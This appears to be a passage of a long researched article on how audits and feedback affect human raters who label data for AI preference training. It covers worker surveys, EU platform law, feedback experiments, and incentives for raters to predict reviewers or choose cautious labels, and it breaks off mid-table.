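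An experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, compared realistic check items with cruder checks that told the rater which option to select. The realistic items produced a larger gap in accuracy on the rest of the work between raters who got every check right and those who missed at least one. This shows that realistic items are better at identifying careful raters, which helps a company choose whom to keep. The researchers take the larger gap as a sign that realistic items influence raters more strongly, but the comparison doesn't show that anyone became more careful.

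### What workers report

The Alphabet Workers Union and the nonprofit TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Half of the respondents found the metrics for remaining in good standing somewhat unclear, 36 percent found them very unclear, and 14 percent found them completely clear. Thirty-one percent had been suspended, and 88 percent of them were not paid during the suspension.

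The survey is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are among data workers. The organizers recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, and a union has an interest in publicizing bad conditions. The respondents also did many kinds of work, from rating search results to moderating content, and not every suspension had to do with audit scores.

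One worker at GlobalLogic, a vendor that does rating work for Google, described a target of 97 percent accuracy. The instructions didn't cover the range of AI responses workers had to rate. If a company applied that target to audits of 25 labels, a single disagreement would fail the rater, since 24 out of 25 is 96 percent. A rater whose true accuracy was exactly 97 percent would fail 53 percent of these audits. Such a target might be reasonable for fact-checking, but few people could meet it honestly on comparisons that are matters of taste.

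Workers also described trouble getting corrections overturned. A former worker at Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelance raters, said its projects "were subjective but they like to say it is objective". This worker, a business expert, had to appeal after a reviewer without that expertise marked down their work. Managers often preferred not to deal with appeals, and told workers to raise their average by doing more good work because "it's a numbers game". More good work can raise a long-run average, but it can't help someone with 19 agreements out of 25 in a window that has already closed. One successful appeal would raise that person's score from 76 to 80 percent, enough to keep the job.

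In another account from Outlier, a worker was suspended for violating community guidelines, emailed support and got what looked like an automated template in reply. The worker had no formal way to appeal and went three months without pay until a manager stepped in. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, said the platform justifies its silence about suspensions as a way to stop scammers. She thinks this punishes honest workers too.

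Other evidence on vendors' current rules is limited. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, describe expert checks as the industry's usual method of quality control. They give 80 percent as an example of a possible penalty threshold, but this refers to the share of careful labels, not to agreement.

### Suspensions under EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, would give some raters a right to the explanations that these workers lacked. By a person's first working day, platforms must disclose what data automated systems use to make or support decisions about them, how much weight the main factors carry, and the grounds for suspension. A human must make any decision to suspend or terminate an account.

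If an automated system made or supported the decision, the platform must also give written reasons by the day it takes effect and name a contact person who can discuss it. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a substantiated written reply. If the suspension infringed the worker's rights, the platform must reverse it or, if that isn't possible, pay compensation. These rules would very likely cover software that calculates scorecards and flags raters who fall below a threshold. A reviewer's correction of a single label is probably too minor to be covered.

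The directive applies to platforms based anywhere in the world if the person does the work in the EU. Its rules on automated management protect freelancers as well as employees, and people who work through a subcontractor must get the same protection. The preamble mentions online platforms that split work into small tasks "such as tagging". It doesn't name preference rating, which resembles that kind of work. A vendor that uses no automated monitoring or decision-making to manage its raters is not a platform under the directive.

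The directive doesn't set a minimum number of audited labels or a standard of accuracy for the score. A company could truthfully write that a rater had scored 76 percent against a threshold of 80, even if she were the unlucky rater from the example above. She could use the review to contest particular labels, but it isn't yet clear how much of the audit the company would have to show her.

Most of these rights don't yet exist in national law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt them, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reported that the upper house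 of Germany's parliament was still asking the government for a draft bill shortly before the deadline. An EU directive generally binds governments, not private companies, until a country writes it into its own law, so a rater in Germany can't yet rely on it to demand reasons from a private vendor.

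## Whether feedback makes labels more accurate

Most experiments that gave feedback to some workers and not others found that it improved their work. The gains were usually small, and some may have come from weaker workers quitting. The researchers could measure accuracy because their tasks had right answers, or at least a judge whose ratings served as the standard. None of the experiments described here asked people to compare chatbot responses, so applying their results to preference raters is an inference.

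### Experiments on crowd work

In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to draw a box around every face in photographs containing 1 to 14 faces. The score for each face was the area shared by the worker's box and the correct box, as a percentage of the total area the two boxes covered, and a missed face scored 0.

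Workers who did the ordinary version of the task averaged 73.7. Those who did a version in which about one image in five was visible gold averaged 75.5. After submitting each gold image, they saw the correct boxes next to their own, a score for each box and the number of faces they had missed. The instructions also warned them that poor results could exclude them from future tasks, so the warning may explain part of the 1.8-point gain.

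The researchers tried four other ways to improve the work: paying by the number of faces, paying a bonus for correct boxes, splitting images into small jobs, and having workers build on each other's boxes. None beat the ordinary version. This doesn't show that feedback works better than money in general, because the bonus scheme guaranteed only four cents per image, and workers may not have trusted the researchers to pay the rest.

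A more elaborate version of visible gold raised the average to 79.3. That is 5.6 points higher than the ordinary version, a gain the researchers report as 7.5 percent. Workers got more gold items at the start and another one right after each failure. They could earn bonuses for good results, and the researchers could block anyone who failed three gold items in a row. A banner showed each worker's running accuracy and quality tier. Because so many things changed at once, it is hard to say which of them mattered. When the researchers compared bonuses with warnings separately, they found no significant difference.

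Jin, Carman and Xie (2016), in *A Little Competition Never Hurt Anyone's Relevance Assessments*, tested two kinds of feedback on online workers who judged whether web pages were highly relevant, relevant or not relevant to a search. Some workers saw their own accuracy next to their group's average, others saw a leaderboard, and a control group saw neither. The researchers compared the workers' answers with those of expert assessors.

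The feedback can also come from software. In *LabelAId*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited 34 people to mark curb ramps, obstacles, missing sidewalks and similar features in street-level images. Half of them saw a pop-up whenever a model predicted a mistake, based on clues such as whether they had zoomed in. The pop-up contained a tip about that kind of label and a question about whether they were sure. Two researchers later checked every label.

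The product-review experiment by Dow and colleagues also had a control group, which wrote reviews without any assessment. The table compares the results of all four studies. The number of people includes both groups in each comparison, except in the two face-box rows, which count only the workers without feedback.

| Task | Feedback | People | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing boxes around faces (Hettiachchi and colleagues) | Visible gold | 24 without feedback | 73.7 out of 100 | 75.5 |
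| Same task | Visible gold with running score, bonuses and blocking | Same 24 without feedback | 73.7 out of 100 | 79.3 |
| Judging web pages (Jin and colleagues) | Own accuracy and group average | 84 | 45.4% correct | 43.2% (not significant) |
| Same task | Leaderboard | 92 | 45.4% correct | 47.9% (not significant) |
| Same task, with test questions and a bonus for the ten best workers in both groups | Leaderboard | 197 | 51.2% correct | 52.9% |
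| Marking sidewalk features (Li and colleagues) | Pop-ups about suspected mistakes | 34 | 64% of labels correct | 89% |
| Writing product reviews (Dow and colleagues) | Expert's assessment | 85 | 5.69 out of 9 | 6.01 |
| Same task | Self-assessment | 69 | 5.69 out of 9 | 6.35 |

### What kind of feedback helped

In the first experiment by Jin and colleagues, neither the accuracy figures nor the leaderboard made a significant difference by themselves. The researchers then offered a $1 bonus to each of the ten best workers in a group. Accuracy was 42.6 percent with the bonus alone and 46.9 percent when workers could also see a leaderboard of estimated correct answers, but this difference wasn't significant either. Only a larger experiment found a significant effect. Both groups had the bonus and feedback on test questions, and adding a leaderboard for one group raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage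 points (p = 0.039).

The leaderboards didn't show workers which pages they had misjudged. Someone who learns that she ranks 31st out of 48 knows she should do better, but not how. A preference rater who receives only a scorecard has the same problem, so scorecards without corrections probably don't make labels much more accurate.

The pop-ups in the sidewalk study were more specific and had a much larger effect. Li and colleagues report that the pop-ups raised precision, the share of a person's labels that are correct, by 19.2 percent. The gain came from fewer wrong labels, 165 with pop-ups against 744 in the control group, while the number of correct labels was about the same, 1,318 against 1,347. Curb ramps account for four-fifths of the drop in wrong labels, with 23 wrong curb-ramp labels in the pop-up group against 487 in the control group.

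One participant had been labeling driveways as curb ramps until they read on a screen of common mistakes that driveways don't count. If others made the same mistake, a single misunderstood rule could explain most of the improvement. With curb ramps excluded, the share of correct labels still rose, but only from 78 to 86 percent. Accuracy in a preference project might jump similarly after feedback corrects a misreading that many raters share, such as using "about the same" for any pair of bad responses. Once raters understood the rule, further feedback would have less to correct.

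*Assessing the Influence of Feedback Strategies on Errors in Crowdsourced Annotation of Tumor Images*, by Libreros, Gamboa and colleagues (2025), also supports telling people about common mistakes. The researchers compared basic training with training based on earlier workers' errors, and tested adding instant feedback. Instant feedback during both training and the task reduced errors, and workers paid more attention to difficult images. They stayed more attentive when the feedback included other workers' mistakes. A reviewer who sees hundreds of audits could collect the most frequent errors in the same way.

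Hettiachchi and colleagues summarize an earlier study by Gadiraju and others (2015), in which training with visible gold improved performance by 5 percent and reduced the time taken by 40 percent across four tasks, including spam detection and image transcription. Every question in that study had a known answer, so workers could get feedback on any mistake, whereas preference raters get feedback only on the work that someone audits.

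Feedback can also work by making people feel watched. Eight of the 17 people who got pop-ups felt that an AI was watching them, and nobody in the control group did. Li and colleagues suspect that this feeling contributed to the better results. That would help explain why people who saw more pop-ups were no more precise than people who saw fewer. But the people who made the most mistakes probably also triggered the most pop-ups, which could also explain this.

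### Better workers or fewer weak ones

Feedback can raise the average quality of labels by driving some raters away. In the face-box experiment, workers could stop whenever they liked, and many in the visible-gold groups left after a few images. Hettiachchi and colleagues saw this as a welcome sign that the checks put some workers off. A company might welcome it too, since it is paying for labels, whether or not the raters learn. But it would then need a steady supply of replacements, and it couldn't expect the same gain from a fixed team.

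The evidence for the basic version of visible gold is also weaker than the significance tests suggest. Only 24 people produced its results, but the tests treat each submission as if it came from a different person. A few unusually careful or careless workers could move an average by 1.8 points. The evidence for the elaborate version is stronger because its gain is larger, but that version also blocked poor workers, which may account for part of the gain.

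Dropout was an even bigger problem in the product-review experiment. According to Dow and colleagues, 47 percent of people without feedback left before finishing all six reviews, compared with 61 percent of those assessed by an expert and 78 percent of those who assessed themselves. They acknowledged that poor writers may have left when they realized someone would judge their work. However, the ratings of reviews by people who assessed themselves rose by about a quarter of a point from one review to the next, while the control group's ratings stayed flat. This is better evidence of learning than the averages, because it follows the same people over time. With expert assessment, the rise was only a tenth of a point per review and could have been due to chance.

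The sidewalk study's result is hard to attribute to weak workers leaving, because its participants joined organized sessions and both groups labeled the same eight routes. The study is small, with 17 people in each group.

### Whose standard the work meets

In the product-review experiment, the expert who wrote the feedback also rated the reviews. The expert didn't know which group each writer belonged to, which rules out simple favoritism, but writers could still have learned what this particular expert liked. The researchers later asked online workers to rate the same reviews and kept the ratings from 408 of them. Those ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

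This could mean that the feedback taught people to satisfy one judge without making their reviews better for other readers. The online workers may also have been too inconsistent to detect a real improvement. Their combined ratings agreed only weakly with the expert's (kappa of 0.20). The self-assessment group never saw the expert's comments but did at least as well by the expert's ratings. It used the same list of criteria, so the list may have mattered more than the expert's personal taste.

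A preference rater's agreement rate has the same weakness, because the reviewers who correct the rater also set the standard. This confusion is much less likely in tasks that involve faces or curb ramps.

### Training people to follow a preference rule

The task in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) was closer to preference rating, because participants compared two options and chose one. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The options were short paths in a computer game where a van moves around a grid, usually losing a point for each move and gaining one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned the game and its points before they compared any paths.

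Even people who know the points can reasonably prefer different paths. One rule is to choose the path with the higher score so far. Another is to add the most the van could still earn from where each path ends, and choose the path with the higher total.

In an invented example, the van picks up a coin on path A while driving away from the destination and has −2 points. On path B, it drives straight toward the destination and has −3. The van could still earn at most 40 points from the end of A and 46 from the end of B, so the best possible final scores are 38 and 43. B therefore has the higher best possible final score, even though A has the higher score so far.

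The rule matters because an algorithm that learns from people's choices depends on an assumption about how they choose. The algorithm uses the same formula as the reward model for chatbots, but with the score so far or the best possible final score in place of the reward model's scores. If people compare something else, the algorithm can produce wrong estimates of what they value.

The researchers call the second rule the regret model. A path's regret is the number of points it gives up compared with the best possible play:

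regret = V(start) − [score so far + V(end)]

V is the most the van can earn from a given position. The two paths in each comparison start at the same place, so V(start) is the same for both, and the path with less regret has the higher best possible final score.

Ten people trained on each rule. They learned to calculate the relevant quantity, with feedback on their answers, and studied a worked example. They then practiced on two sets of six comparisons. After each choice, they were told whether it was right under the rule and why. A control group of ten learned the game but neither rule. Everyone then made 50 comparisons on another map without feedback.

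The researchers had set the points, so they could calculate which path each rule favored in every comparison. This let them check choices that would otherwise have been a matter of preference. They also repeated the experiment with new participants, who trained on the van game and then compared paths in a different game, about a spaceship. The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule.

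| Game used for the final comparisons | Rule | Control group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van | Higher score so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Van | Higher best possible final score | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Spaceship | Higher score so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Spaceship | Higher best possible final score | 72.9% | 72.6% |

Training on the simpler rule had a large effect in both games. Training on the other rule had a smaller effect in the van game and none in the spaceship game. People in the control groups already tended to follow that rule, which left less room for improvement. Participants also reported that the rule was harder to apply and concentrate on in the spaceship game, and the researchers suspect the calculations tired them out.

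We can't tell how much of this came from feedback, because the trained groups also got instructions, worked examples and a different question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while people trained on the simpler rule were asked to choose the path with the highest score so far. In a separate experiment without training, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the question, to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and agreement with that rule rose from 54.8 to 65.2 percent. The wording could account for a good part of the 22-point gain in the van game. A preference project that needs raters to put accuracy before style might get some of the benefit of feedback by asking a clearer question.

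People also learned to follow a rule they didn't fully accept. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), those who trained on the score so far in the van game rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who trained on the best possible final score. Training changed choices most where people were least convinced of the rule. If preference raters respond similarly, a sharp rise in label agreement after feedback doesn't show that the feedback persuaded them.

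Closer agreement with a rule didn't always produce a better trained model. The researchers used the labels to work out the game's points, then tested how well a van would drive if it pursued those points. Training people on the best possible final score led to near-perfect driving more often. In the van game, training them on the score so far led to worse results than no training, even though their choices matched the rule far more often. The researchers attribute this at least partly to a shortage of comparisons in which one path ends early, which the algorithm needs to work out the points under that rule. So a company could teach its raters a standard and still train a poor model if it chooses the comparisons badly.

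The researchers describe their method as changing how people express their values without changing the values themselves. They could make this distinction because they had set the points in advance. Nobody has assigned points to a story about the Berlin Wall, so a company that trains raters to prefer the shorter answer can't easily tell whether it has corrected how they apply a shared standard or replaced their taste.

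### After the feedback stops

Some gains outlast the feedback, at least briefly. The workers who learned to judge nutrients from a dietitian's answers did better on the next five meals, which they judged without feedback, and the people who trained on the van game made all 50 of their final comparisons without feedback. But these tests came right after the training, so they don't show whether a rater still applies a correction a month later.

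Early feedback may not be enough to maintain quality over a long stretch of work. Hettiachchi and colleagues split the face-box results by how many images workers had already completed. Quality declined over time in the ordinary version and when workers got all their visible gold at the beginning, but it held steady when gold items kept appearing. Workers presumably still knew how to do the task, so regular feedback probably helped mostly by keeping them careful. For preference raters, this suggests that an audit program should continue after raters have learned the guidelines, though at a lower rate. One version of visible gold used 11 gold items in the first 100 images instead of 20 and held quality just as steady.

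The sidewalk study also gives some reason to doubt that feedback leads to lasting learning. Li and colleagues quizzed participants before and after the session, asking them to pick out correct examples of each feature. Scores rose by 1.31 points in the group with pop-ups and by 1.35 points in the group without them. The pop-ups made people's labels much more precise while they worked but didn't increase their gains on the quiz. The quiz was short, and both groups had studied the same illustrated tutorials, so it might have missed a real difference. Still, a company shouldn't assume that raters who do well with hints would do equally well without them.

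### Employees, clinicians and examiners

There is much more research on feedback outside labeling, and its results are just as uneven. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 measured effects from many kinds of tasks. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, enough to lift a typical person above about two-thirds of those who got none. But in more than a third of the effects, feedback made performance worse. Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback becomes less effective as it draws attention away from the task and toward the self. Correcting a rater about a wrong date keeps her attention on the response, while telling her how she ranks or threatening to remove her could shift it to her own standing.

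The closest equivalent to auditing raters is in medicine, where someone checks a sample of a clinician's records against recommended practice and reports the results back. In the 2025 edition of the Cochrane review *Audit and feedback*, which covers 292 studies, Ivers and colleagues found a median improvement of 2.7 percentage points in how often clinicians followed recommended practice. The middle half of the results ranged from no improvement to 8.6 points. The average, weighted toward larger studies, was 6.2 points. These figures may be optimistic for preference labeling, because many clinical recommendations rest on firmer evidence than a reviewer's view of which answer is better.

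Scoring language tests is more like preference rating, because examiners apply written criteria that leave room for judgment. In *Investigating the effectiveness of individualized feedback to rating behavior*, Knoch (2011) gave examiners individual reports on their scoring over several rounds and found no clear effect on their later scoring.

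## Predicting the reviewer instead of judging the responses

A rater who wants a higher agreement rate can study the responses more closely, or she can study the reviewer. After a few corrections she may know that this reviewer likes long answers to children's questions, and she can then pick the long answer whatever she thinks of it. Such reviewer prediction raises her score just as better judgment would. (If her own taste has moved toward the reviewer's, she isn't predicting, because she reports what she really thinks.)

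### When switching pays

A small model shows when a rater has reason to do this. Let a be the chance of an audit multiplied by what a miss costs her, and let h be what it is worth to her to give her own view, out of pride in the work or a dislike of lying. Her gain from choosing label x is

a · P(reviewer says x), plus h if x is her own view.

In the version of the Berlin Wall comparison where both responses have the right date, the rater prefers A, the short one. But the reviewer has corrected her toward longer answers before, so she thinks there is a 0.6 chance the reviewer will choose B. Ignoring ties, she gains 0.4a + h from choosing A and 0.6a from choosing B, so she switches to B when 0.2a is greater than h.

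If her own view is worth 10 cents to her, the audit rate and the penalty decide what she does:

| Chance of audit | Cost of a miss | a | 0.2a | Her label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $2 | $0.30 | 6 cents | A |
| 50% | $2 | $1.00 | 20 cents | B |
| 5% | $5 | $0.25 | 5 cents | A |
| 15% | $5 | $0.75 | 15 cents | B |
| 5% | $20 | $1.00 | 20 cents | B |

Rare audits with harsh penalties give her as much reason to switch as frequent audits with mild ones. Her decision also depends on how confident she is about the reviewer's answer. If she were 90 percent sure that the reviewer would say B, she would switch when 0.8a exceeded h, as it already does in the top row.

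Under a removal threshold, the cost of a miss depends on how close the rater is to losing the job. The rater in the earlier example agrees with reviewers 85 percent of the time and fails with six disagreements in 25 audited labels. One more miss makes her fail only if she has exactly five among the other 24, which has about a 15 percent chance of happening. If losing the job would cost her $1,000, an audited miss costs her about $147 on average. With 15 percent of labels audited, she should switch to the reviewer's likely choice unless her own view is worth more than about $4.40 per label to her. For a rater who agrees 97 percent of the time, the same calculation gives less than 2 cents. The pressure to switch is strongest near the threshold, and a careful rater with unusual taste is likely to be there.

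The rater also needs to know something about the reviewer. Without that, her own view is usually her best guess, since a response that seems clearer to her will probably seem clearer to another careful reader. Corrections can teach her where the reviewer's taste differs. The model leaves out effort, but effort probably adds to the temptation to predict the reviewer, because she can see which response is longer in a second, while reading both takes minutes.

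### Yes men

Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary firms. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm judges their performance subjectively. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, sums up the basic model. A boss wants to estimate some number and has a rough estimate already. An employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn more about the number, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

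This makes the employee work, because a good estimate of the number is also a good guess at the boss's estimate. But it also rewards her for finding out what the boss thinks. If her own work points to 10 and she hears that the boss is leaning toward 14, the answer that pays her best is somewhere in between, and the boss loses part of what her work showed.

In Prendergast's theory, the incentive to conform comes from the firm's need to get workers to make an effort, so it arises even if the boss isn't vain. A firm may therefore do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. For an audit program, that would mean lowering a, which would also give raters less reason to take care. Unlike the rater in the contract models by Liu and colleagues, Prendergast's worker can earn more without taking more care.

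*Why Yes Men* points out that a boss in this model should hide his opinion until the last moment and keep employees from comparing estimates, yet real bosses of yes men usually make their opinions clear. One explanation it offers is that these bosses have bosses too, who judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, list the creation of yes men among the problems with monitoring supervisors' decisions directly. If a company audits its reviewers, the reviewers, like the raters, have a reason to predict what the people above them think.

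Audit feedback only partly follows the advice to hide opinions. The rater sees the reviewer's verdict after she has submitted her label, so it can't influence that label, but she learns from the explanation what the reviewer may want next time.

### Paying people to match

Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, analyzed a related arrangement in which two people answer the same question separately and earn more the closer their answers are. In the ESP game, for example, two players type words for a picture and score when their words match. A player who recognizes a woodcock may type "bird" because the other player may not know the species.

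Waggoner and Chen's model assumes that the players start with the same beliefs, can't communicate, and know what kinds of things the other can tell apart. They proved that the game then has a stable outcome in which both players give the right answer according to their common knowledge, meaning what both know, both know that both know, and so on. They also proved that no payment scheme can guarantee more detailed answers than this unless someone can verify the answers or the designer makes assumptions about what the players know. Another stable outcome is for both players to give the same answer every time, whatever they see.

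One of their examples, with two raters in place of the players, shows how far this can go. Rosa and Tom each say which response is better and are paid only if they match. There are three kinds of comparison:

| Kind of comparison | How common | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | A |
| 2 | 35% | B |
| 3 | 25% | B |

Rosa can't tell kind 2 from kind 3, but she knows that B is better in both. Tom can't tell kind 1 from kind 2, so his honest answer to either is A, which is right slightly more often. When Rosa sees a comparison of kind 2 or 3, there is a 58 percent chance that it is kind 2 and that Tom will say A, so she says A too. Rosa now always says A, so Tom does best by always saying A as well, even on comparisons of kind 3, where both of them know that B is better.

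An audit differs from this game because the company doesn't usually pay the reviewer for matching the rater. If the reviewer gives an honest opinion, the rater only has to predict that opinion. But the rater can still end up leaving out specialist knowledge. When a reviewer without business expertise marked down the work of the business expert at Outlier, the expert had a reason to leave out whatever only an expert would notice, just as the player leaves out the woodcock.

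### Learning the pattern of answers

There is experimental evidence that people pick up patterns from feedback and apply them to later items. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) asked Mechanical Turk workers to label products returned by an online retailer's search. For the search "iPhone", an iPhone was "Matching" and an iPhone case was "Not Matching". The other labels were "Off Topic" and "Spam".

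Workers began with 20 visible gold items. After each mistake, they saw the right answer and the reason for it. The real work included five more gold items for every 20 products. Workers who did badly got a warning, and the researchers blocked those who didn't improve. Of the 255 people who came to the task, 149 started the training and 116 passed it.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to five versions of the task with the same instructions but different mixes of correct answers among the gold items. In the test set used to measure the results, 82.67 percent of the products were Not Matching. In the table, recall is the share of the Not Matching products that workers labeled correctly, and precision is the share of workers' Not Matching labels that were correct.

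| Gold items that were Not Matching | Workers who passed | Average accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 19 | 69.0% | 70.4% | 90.9% |
| 23.3% | 18 | 70.8% | 71.4% | 89.5% |
| 47.3% | 25 | 74.9% | 77.4% | 93.0% |
| 56% | 37 | 76.3% | 80.0% | 91.7% |
| 84% | 17 | 79.0% | 82.8% | 91.5% |

Workers caught more of the non-matching products when Not Matching had been the right answer more often in the gold items. Le and colleagues concluded that workers notice which answers are common and use that knowledge on later items. A dishonest worker could do this without looking at the products. Always answering Not Matching would have scored 82.67 percent, higher than the average score in any group of workers.

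Practice may explain part of the trend, since workers in the 8 percent group saw only one or two Not Matching products among their first 20 gold items. But practice should also make people better at recognizing the exceptions. By a rough calculation from the table's averages, workers in the 47.3 percent group wrongly put about 28 percent of the other products into Not Matching, compared with about 37 percent in the 84 percent group. This suggests that workers in the 84 percent group had learned to favor the common answer. The figure was also fairly high in the 8 percent group, at 34 percent, perhaps because those workers hadn't learned what counted as Not Matching. The groups were small, so chance could account for some of these differences.

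The mix of items can shift people's judgments even without feedback. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016) had 20 workers judge each of six batches of 30 documents and gave no corrections. When 90 percent of a batch was irrelevant, precision was worst if the relevant documents came last. In evenly split batches, order made no significant difference. So some of the effect that Le and colleagues found may come from the gold items rather than the corrections.

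Their experiment also provides little evidence about reviewers' taste. Experts had judged the gold items in advance, and the instructions explained the labels, so workers were learning how often an answer was right, not what a particular person liked. The experiment doesn't show that anyone labeled a product against their own view, either. It does support the narrower inference that if eight out of ten corrections favor the longer response, preference raters will probably notice and start to favor longer responses.

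### What workers say about guessing

Facebook's moderators had a strong incentive to agree with their auditors. For *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (2019), Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a vendor that moderated posts for Facebook in Phoenix. Auditors checked 50 or 60 of the roughly 1,500 decisions a moderator made each week. The target was 95 percent, which allows two or three misses in a sample of that size, and moderators who fell below it risked their jobs. Removing the right post for the wrong reason also counted as a miss.

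"Accuracy is only judged by agreement," said a moderator whom Newton calls Miguel. If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision counted as correct. But Miguel described applying the policy even when it made no sense to him, rather than guessing at the auditor's answer. Two former auditors told Newton that moderators regularly lobbied them to reverse decisions, although the rules forbade it, and one sometimes found moderators waiting at his car.

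Guessing is harder to avoid when the rules don't settle a case. Facebook had different rules for mocking "premature" deaths and other deaths, and moderators didn't know which to apply to memes about Senator John McCain, who had died at 81. A moderator quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death* said they had no set definition of "premature" and that people seemed to be treating every death as premature. Managers at Cognizant discouraged moderators from taking questions to Facebook, so a moderator in doubt couldn't easily find out what the client wanted.

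Some vendors encourage workers to think about what the client wants. Managers at an Argentine company described in *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) told data workers to consider "what the client might want and what would bring more value to them". For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), researchers asked image labelers and their managers what quality meant, and most said in some form that it meant doing what the client expects. These workers generally took their doubts to a superior, which is more reliable than guessing.

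First-hand accounts of reviewer prediction by chatbot raters are hard to find. The former Outlier worker who called its projects subjective described conditions that encourage it, but didn't report doing it. One contractor who has trained models for several companies told Cox in 2026 about a different behavior, choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. In the model's terms, this person put no value on an honest label and evidently didn't fear an audit much. They also weren't sure how much difference it made, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

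### Why shared errors do more damage

The contractor has a point about the random choices, because random errors mostly cancel out if many other people label independently. But raters who predict the same reviewer will share that reviewer's errors, which do not cancel out.

Suppose n raters score the same response. Call a rater's error the gap between her score and the score that the company's intended standard would give. If every rater's errors have the same variance, and the errors of any two raters have correlation r, the error variance of their average is

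r + (1 − r)/n

times that of a single rater. The second term shrinks as the company adds raters, but r stays.

| Correlation between raters' errors | 1 rater | 5 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

When the correlation between raters is 0.6, five raters provide about as much information as one and a half independent ones, and hiring 95 more adds very little. The data still looks better on measures of agreement because the raters agree with each other more.

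Many preference projects collect only one label per comparison, so there are no repeated labels to average. But a reward model learns from thousands of similar comparisons, so scattered errors should still largely cancel, while a shared bias toward longer responses would remain. This is an inference from the formula, which doesn't describe reward models exactly.

The product-search experiment is consistent with this. Le and colleagues collected five trusted judgments for each product and took the majority answer. Majority votes were most accurate, at 87.67 percent, in the group with the most even mix of Matching and Not Matching gold items. In the group whose gold items were 84 percent Not Matching, the average worker was more accurate, but the majority vote was right only 85 percent of the time.

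As a rough benchmark, if five people choose independently between two labels and each is right 74.9 percent of the time, like the average worker in the even group, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If each is right 79 percent of the time, the majority is right about 93 percent of the time. The even group came close to its benchmark, while the other group fell 8 points short, which is what would happen if its workers missed the same exceptions. Differences in how hard the products were would also create shared errors, but both groups faced that problem.

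### When prediction is part of the job

When raters predict the reviewer, they are sometimes just learning the job. OpenAI's contractors rate responses against written guides. According to Cox, one guide describes the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show that the company wants ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. A rater may enjoy a flattering reply and still mark it down because she expects the reviewer to. She is applying the standard the company hired her to apply, much as Miguel applied rules he disagreed with.

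This defense works when the reviewer's corrections follow from a standard the company chose on purpose and the rater has to judge the responses to predict those corrections. She has to do so if the reviewer checks dates, but not if the reviewer just likes long answers. A standard like "appropriately warm" is somewhere in between, because two conscientious reviewers can disagree about how much warmth is appropriate, and the rater may learn only what one of them likes.

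The defense is weaker if the company wants to know how tastes differ, because every successful prediction then hides the rater's own opinion, which the company was paying for. It can also fail when the reviewer sincerely applies the right standard but knows less than the rater. Suppose the rater recognizes a fake quotation in the longer response and doubts that the reviewer will look it up. The guidelines put accuracy first, so the company would want her to choose the shorter response, but choosing the longer one is safer for her score.

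## Fear of being marked wrong and cautious labels

A rater who can't predict the reviewer's judgment can still protect her score by choosing a label that is hard to mark wrong. She only needs to know which answers are risky.

Suppose again that both Berlin Wall responses have the right date, and the rater thinks A, the short one, is better for a twelve-year-old. To be safe, she might rate A only "slightly better" or choose a tie. She might switch to B because it contains more facts, since a reviewer can count facts but can't check her feeling about what children will read. If the project lets raters skip items, she might skip this one and wait for an arithmetic question. These examples are inferences from how audits work. Many ties in a dataset can also mean that the responses were very similar.

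Raters who mark safety problems can be cautious by flagging too much. Suppose the penalty for missing a problem is ten times the penalty for a false alarm, and a rater thinks the reviewer will see a problem with probability s. Flagging gives her the lower expected penalty when 10s is greater than 1 − s, or when s is above 1/11 (about 9 percent). She will therefore flag responses that she thinks are 90 percent likely to pass. The company wants this if it would accept ten false alarms to avoid one miss. If it penalizes misses more heavily, relative to false alarms, than its own tradeoff justifies, it gets more flags than it wants.

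### Why a tie can be the safest answer

A seven-point preference scale can be numbered from +3 for "A much better" to −3 for "B much better", with 0 for a tie. A rater might think A is slightly better (+1) but expect reviewers to split evenly between +1 and −1. If the company passes any label within one step of the reviewer's, a tie will always pass, because it is one step from both +1 and −1. Her honest label is two steps from −1, so it will pass only half the time.

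The table shows her chance of passing under each of the three scoring rules described earlier.

| Her label | Exact match | Within one step | Same response favored, or both ties |
|---|---|---|---|
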